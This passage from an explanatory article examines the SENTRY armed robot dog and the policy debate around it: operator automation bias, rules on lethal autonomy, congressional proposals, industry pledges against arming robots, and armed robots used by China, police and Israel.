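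How far these results apply to SENTRY depends on what its software shows the operator. If an alert identifies only a person, without classifying that person as an enemy, the operator has less advice to over-trust. OKSI has advertised threat ranking as a coming enhancement. With it, a person ranked as a top threat would look like an enemy before the operator had studied the video.

When most alerts are about harmless people, a small drop in the operator's skepticism can greatly increase the share of approvals that are wrong. Suppose the software raises 100 alerts about people, 10 of whom are attackers. An operator who approves fire on 9 of the attackers and 5% of the 90 others would authorize shooting 4 or 5 harmless people, about a third of everyone approved. If trust in the machine raised that error rate to 20%, the operator would approve fire on 18 harmless people and the same 9 attackers.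 Two-thirds of the approvals would then be wrong, even though a person made every decision.

The radio link can also fail. If it fails before the operator approves a shot, a gun with a human in the loop should hold its fire. That protects bystanders, but it also lets an enemy with a jammer stop the gun from firing, which gives the military a reason to want one that can continue without an operator. If the link fails after approval, the operator can no longer call off the shot when the target surrenders or a child walks into view.

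The 2012 edition of the directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, after losing communications, not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition omits that sentence, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the same limit. It also lists communications loss and jamming among the failures that designers must guard against, and it requires a weapon to stop or seek more input from the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area. These provisions do not specify how long an approval should last once the operator can no longer see the target.

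A good reply to these worries is that a SENTRY operator could make better decisions than a soldier with an ordinary rifle. Someone aiming a remote gun by hand has to find the target, keep the sights on it and estimate its distance while deciding whether to shoot. If software handles the tracking, the operator is free to look at the person's hands, check for bystanders or call a commander. The operator is also out of the line of fire, so they may be able to wait when a frightened soldier at a gate would shoot.

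The reply is plausible for a slow situation on a perimeter, if the operator uses the time saved for judgment. A commander could instead use that time to have one operator watch several guns, or to demand faster answers. It would be useful to show the same operators staged scenes of armed and unarmed people, with and without the software, and count the wrong approvals, but no known test of SENTRY has done this.

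### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

The rules may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on artificial intelligence in national security. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that it gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on September 3.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He quotes the memorandum's aim of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warns that weaker testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He adds that an adversary could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing an incident so that the host country expels US forces. One of his six questions is how the new directive would prevent friendly fire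 by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets, so the question covers SENTRY even if a person approves every shot.

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline for a revised directive, the 2023 edition is still the latest publicly known version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without publishing it. A new edition that alters the definitions or exemptions could change the treatment of all three uses of the robot.

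Congress has considered requiring human judgment by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. It would also write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop that process on its own.

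The draft largely follows a bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and borrows from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. For a SENTRY-type gun, those records could show how often operators rejected the software's suggestions and how long they took to decide.

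The draft still would not require a person to approve every shot. A gun that fires by itself could meet the requirements for supervision and intervention if someone watches it with a stop button. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to require "meaningful human oversight" of any AI-enabled system involved in lethal force.

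The House Armed Services Committee's bill would also tell the Pentagon to revise the directive, but it gives less detail about the result than the Senate draft, according to the Arms Control Association. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the revision would extend the directive to mission planning, including software that helps choose targets before anyone aims a weapon. The outcome was still undecided on October 22, when Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for firm limits in the final bill.

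## The dispute over arming robot dogs

Ghost Robotics showed a Vision 60 with a rifle on its back at an Army trade conference in Washington in October 2021, more than two years before SENTRY became widely known. SWORD International, a Nevada rifle maker, built the gun, which fired 6.5mm Creedmoor, the same cartridge as one of the Marines' later SENTRY guns. New Scientist's *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* (2021) reported that the gun had day and night cameras and an effective range of 1,200 metres. According to Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog*, Ghost said that a person had to operate both the robot and the weapon. The public argument over armed robot dogs therefore began with a simpler gun than SENTRY, which has software that looks for targets.

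Jiren Parikh, then Ghost's chief executive, defended the robot in an interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In remarks that the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn later quoted, he said his aim was "to keep our people from getting hurt". If government customers needed a weapon on the robot, he said, "we're happy for them to do that". He told TechCrunch that Ghost would not dictate how those customers used its robots, but would sell only to the US and allied governments. Much of the later dispute is about his claims that an armed robot protects soldiers and that the customer should decide whether to arm it.

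### The 2022 pledge and Ghost's answer

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, which makes the Spot robot dog, and five other robotics companies published an open letter against arming robots. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and China's Unitree Robotics. The full text is in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. The companies promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so. They also said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

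The pledge is narrower than its title suggests. It concerns robots that are "widely available to the public". In Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, complained of "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm commercial machines. The companies also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. That exception clearly leaves room for missiles and military drones, but it is less clear whether it covers a new combination of a familiar rifle and a walking robot. The pledge provides for no outside inspection and sets no penalty for breaking it.

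The signatories also did not promise to avoid military customers. Task & Purpose pointed out that Boston Dynamics first developed its robots with American military money, though not for armed use.

Ghost Robotics did not sign the letter. In *Robots in the Real World*, the company applauds the letter's spirit but objects that the signatories never defined "general purpose". It argues that policy in a democracy "should be determined by the elected government and not by individual companies", and cites Directive 3000.09 and the State Department's export controls.

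The complaint about the wording is fair, because a manufacturer could give a robot a military model name and say it was no longer general-purpose. Ghost's alternative relies on respect for elected government, but that does not oblige Ghost to work with gun makers, because a company can obey every government rule and still refuse. The rules are also looser than Ghost's argument requires, since the directive lets officials approve a weapon that chooses its own targets.

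*In the GRASP of Death* (2026), an article in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine 34th Street, quotes Ghost's current chief executive, Gavin Kenneally, restating the company's position: "The robot's chain of command starts—and ends—with people." The article also wrongly states that regulations currently prohibit weapons from firing with true autonomy. Kenneally's statement would also be true of an autonomous weapon that a commander had switched on, so it is a weaker assurance than Onyx's claim that a person approves each SENTRY shot.

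### Unitree and the Chinese robots

In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog firing an automatic rifle during drills with Cambodia. The robot weighed 110 pounds, about as much as a Vision 60, according to *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024). A Chinese military spokesman said the robot could "serve as a new member in our urban combat operations".

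Shane does not name the robot's maker, but two reports from August 2026 link Unitree's robots to Chinese troops. The Reuters journalist Martina wrote in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (2026) that state television had shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying soldiers on an exercise. Udinmwen reported in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (2026) that an armed version of the AS2-W, a Unitree robot with wheels on its legs, had appeared in drills in or near Mongolia.

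34th Street Magazine goes further and says Unitree collaborates with the Chinese military to arm its robots, but the television footage does not establish that. An army can buy a commercial robot and attach a weapon itself, as the US Marines presumably did when they fired an anti-armor rocket from a Unitree Go1. If Unitree knowingly helped, it broke its pledge. If the army bought the robots through a dealer, Unitree may have kept its pledge, but the pledge did not prevent its robots from being armed.

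In June 2024, the House of Representatives responded to the Cambodia footage by amending the annual defense bill to require the Pentagon to assess "the threat of rifle-toting robot dogs used by China". The amendment passed without objection, but it still needed the Senate's agreement to become law.

People who favor arming American robots can argue that US troops should not face such machines without an equivalent. But the House had asked for a study of the threat, and another armed robot may not be the best defense. Soldiers could jam an enemy robot's radio link, hit it with a small drone or shoot it.

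China would also have the advantage in a contest of numbers. Unitree's Go2 costs $1,600, about a hundredth of the price of a Vision 60, though the comparison is rough because the Go2 is much smaller. Former researchers told Martina that Unitree based its most successful designs on work funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and other military programs. Kenneally, who took part in that research at Penn, said the Army's project turned into "basically, the first Unitree robot that had any kind of scale". American spending on legged robots has thus already helped a Chinese competitor, so it is doubtful that the United States could keep a lead in armed ones for long.

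### Koditschek's letter and his later view

The best-known critic of the 2021 robot was Daniel Koditschek, a robotics professor at Penn. He supervised the doctorates of Kenneally and his co-founder Avik De, and Ghost built on his laboratory's research into how robots move. In November 2021 he wrote to Ghost's chief executive and asked the company to remove all references to him and his laboratory from its website and publicity. He called the partnership with a gun maker an affront to his research team and wrote that it "corrupts the very aims and nature of robotics research". The longest extracts from his message appear in Action Network's *Petition to Shut Down Ghost Robotics*, a campaign page.

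Koditschek objected specifically to arming small legged robots, arguing that combining guns with their "emerging agility and eventual ubiquity" crossed "a crucial ethical barrier". A legged robot can carry a gun up a staircase or through a house, where larger armed vehicles cannot go, and small robots may one day be cheap enough to be everywhere. He also warned that police forces often acquire military technology, and that existing law may not adequately limit how they use it.

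The letter's most quoted phrase is "weapons of mass destruction". In the extracts, he was writing about hundreds of machines operating as "autonomously coordinated swarms", and The Baffler describes the warning in the same way. 34th Street Magazine overstates his claim by reporting that he applied the phrase to Ghost's robots. The warning does not apply to one SENTRY gun with an operator who approves each shot, but his concern about the police does.

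Koditschek had begun working on the ethics of military robots before Ghost showed the rifle. His laboratory and Perry World House, Penn's global affairs institute, held a symposium on the subject in May 2021. That November, Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek (2021) proposed in *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems* that the robotics profession write ethical guidelines for designers. They also wanted roboticists to advise governments on technical questions, such as what meaningful human control requires. They expected a professional society's position to have more influence than letters from self-selected groups.

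Koditschek told 34th Street in 2026 that these efforts had gained less support than he had hoped. He partly blamed the "huge flows of money" that discourage researchers from studying what their machines can and cannot do. He depends on that money too, and estimated that about 85% of his research support over his career had come from the Defense Department.

By then he had become more sympathetic to his former students. "I'm quite comfortable with the Ghost Robotics position," he said, comparing Ghost to car companies that cannot control what the military does with their vehicles. He would not judge arms manufacturers any more than he would judge people "fighting for their liberty in Ukraine". He said he was horrified by the use of robots in war, but he now thought that voters, rather than individual researchers or companies, would have to set the limits.

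The comparison with cars fits a company that sells an unarmed robot and lets the buyer decide what to attach, but it fits the 2021 exhibit less well, because Ghost displayed its robot there with a rifle already attached. Koditschek had condemned the partnership behind that exhibit.

### Fewer soldiers at risk, or more use of force

Kenneally told 34th Street that weapons on the robots may "keep our armed service members out of harm's way". Part of this argument has support among the companies that signed the pledge. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath told Morley, in *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, that unmanned systems were valuable for the same reason.

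Steinberg writes that soldiers and police call a doorway a "fatal funnel" because whoever enters first may not know what is waiting inside. An unarmed robot already removes much of that risk by going in first and sending back video. The gun helps most when someone inside has to be shot immediately, or when the robot can reach a firing position that would be too dangerous for a soldier. Popular Science also suggested that an armed robot could draw enemy fire while soldiers moved to better positions.

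The main objection is that leaders may use force more readily if they expect to lose fewer soldiers, and that civilians may suffer more of the harm. Human Rights Watch made this argument about fully autonomous weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. It can also apply to remotely fired guns, because they too keep soldiers out of danger.

A short-range robot is unlikely to affect whether a country goes to war, but it could affect smaller decisions, such as whether a commander orders a raid that would have been too risky for troops. The effect on civilians depends on what the commander would have done without the robot. Sending in a robot might spare the neighbors if the alternative was bombing the building, but it would add a gunfight if the alternative was waiting or negotiating. No known study has measured which of these happens more often with armed ground robots.

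### Who answers for a wrongful shooting

One person approves each SENTRY shot, so it should be possible to identify who made the decision, which is an advantage over a weapon that selects people by itself. Identifying that person is less useful when a poor image, automation bias or a hurried commander contributed to a mistaken shot, because responsibility would then be divided among the operator, the commander, the manufacturers and the officials who accepted the weapon.

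Defenders can fairly reply that this happens with ordinary weapons too, for example when a pilot bombs the wrong house because of faulty intelligence. Armed forces investigate such cases, so whether Ghost is right to leave the ethics to government depends on how well the government investigates. 34th Street reports that the Trump administration cut staffing by almost 90% for the Pentagon's work on reducing civilian harm, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a "ruthless" review of the military's legal corps.

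Michael Horowitz, Koditschek's colleague in the 2021 initiative, worked on AI policy at the Pentagon in 2023 and 2024. He told the magazine that federal law and treaties bind the department, and that these obligations stay the same even when the department changes how it meets them. He is right, but the obligations protect civilians only if someone checks whether soldiers have met them.

### Jamming, false signals and capture

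Popular Science warned in 2021 that an enemy could jam an armed robot's radio signal or feed the robot false information. Jamming the signal before the operator approves a shot should stop SENTRY from firing. False information is more dangerous because the operator could approve a shot based on an altered picture or a misplaced map marker. An intruder who could send the firing command would not need the operator's approval.

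The usual defenses against hacking are encryption and authentication, which checks that a command came from the gun's real operator. Onyx has not published how SENTRY uses them. If the gun works over any network, as Onyx claims, its security could vary with the network.

An enemy could also capture the robot, along with its rifle and ammunition. That risk is higher if commanders send robots to places where they would not send soldiers.

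### Police and border forces

SWORD's president, Jeremy Elrod, told Fortune (2023) that the company's armed robot was for sale only to military clients and was "many, many years" from police use, if it ever got there. Fortune also reported that police agencies had approached him about armed robots.

The robot has spread beyond the military. By 2024 the Department of Homeland Security was testing Vision 60s to detect migrants at US borders, according to Billy Penn. In August 2025, Steinberg reports, Pennsylvania police drove one into the back door of a Wilkes-Barre house where an armed suspect was holding out, and the distraction helped officers enter safely. The robots carried no known weapons in either case.

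In 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver explosives that killed a gunman who had shot several officers. A police force that already owns a Vision 60 would need only the gun and permission to use it. Koditschek's warning about weak legal limits is therefore more persuasive than Elrod's forecast, which depends on sales policies that companies can change.

### Vision 60s in Gaza

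Billy Penn's 2024 account of Vision 60s in Gaza relies on reporting by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Israeli forces sent the robots into buildings, tunnels and open ground to look for booby traps and fighters. Some of the robots carried the Rooster, a small drone that can enter a building ahead of soldiers. The Wall Street Journal reported that the army found the robots heavy and expensive for tunnel work and preferred small quadcopters.

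Billy Penn found no news reports of Vision 60s carrying weapons in Gaza. 34th Street Magazine describes a 2023 Israeli television segment in which the robots fire assault rifles, but this does not prove that armed Vision 60s have been used in combat. The magazine also reports that the Rooster's manufacturer has recently marketed it for "surgical strikes inside buildings". A Vision 60 carrying a Rooster equipped for such strikes would be part of an armed system even without a rifle, but there is no good evidence that Israel has used the two robots that way.

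Unarmed scouting can still contribute to killing, because soldiers can act on what the robot finds. Protesters in Philadelphia considered this reason enough to demand that Penn evict Ghost from its Pennovation site. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025) reported that in January 2025, after months of protests, the company announced it would move elsewhere in the city. Ghost attributed the move to growth.

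### The UN talks

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, responded to the reports from Gaza by calling for new laws on autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

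SENTRY, used as Onyx describes it, would probably fall outside the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon that the Geneva experts have been discussing. Their 2025 working text describes such a weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. SENTRY's software can identify a person, but the operator intervenes before the gun fires. The same hardware could meet the definition if it had an automatic firing mode, and later drafts could change the definition.

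The campaign would also permit some remotely fired guns, since it "is not seeking to ban weapons that operate under meaningful human control", according to a statement quoted in *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, a post on a robotics forum. Its supporters and SENTRY's makers could therefore accept the same rule and still disagree about whether an operator who has two seconds and a grainy thermal image to decide has meaningful control.
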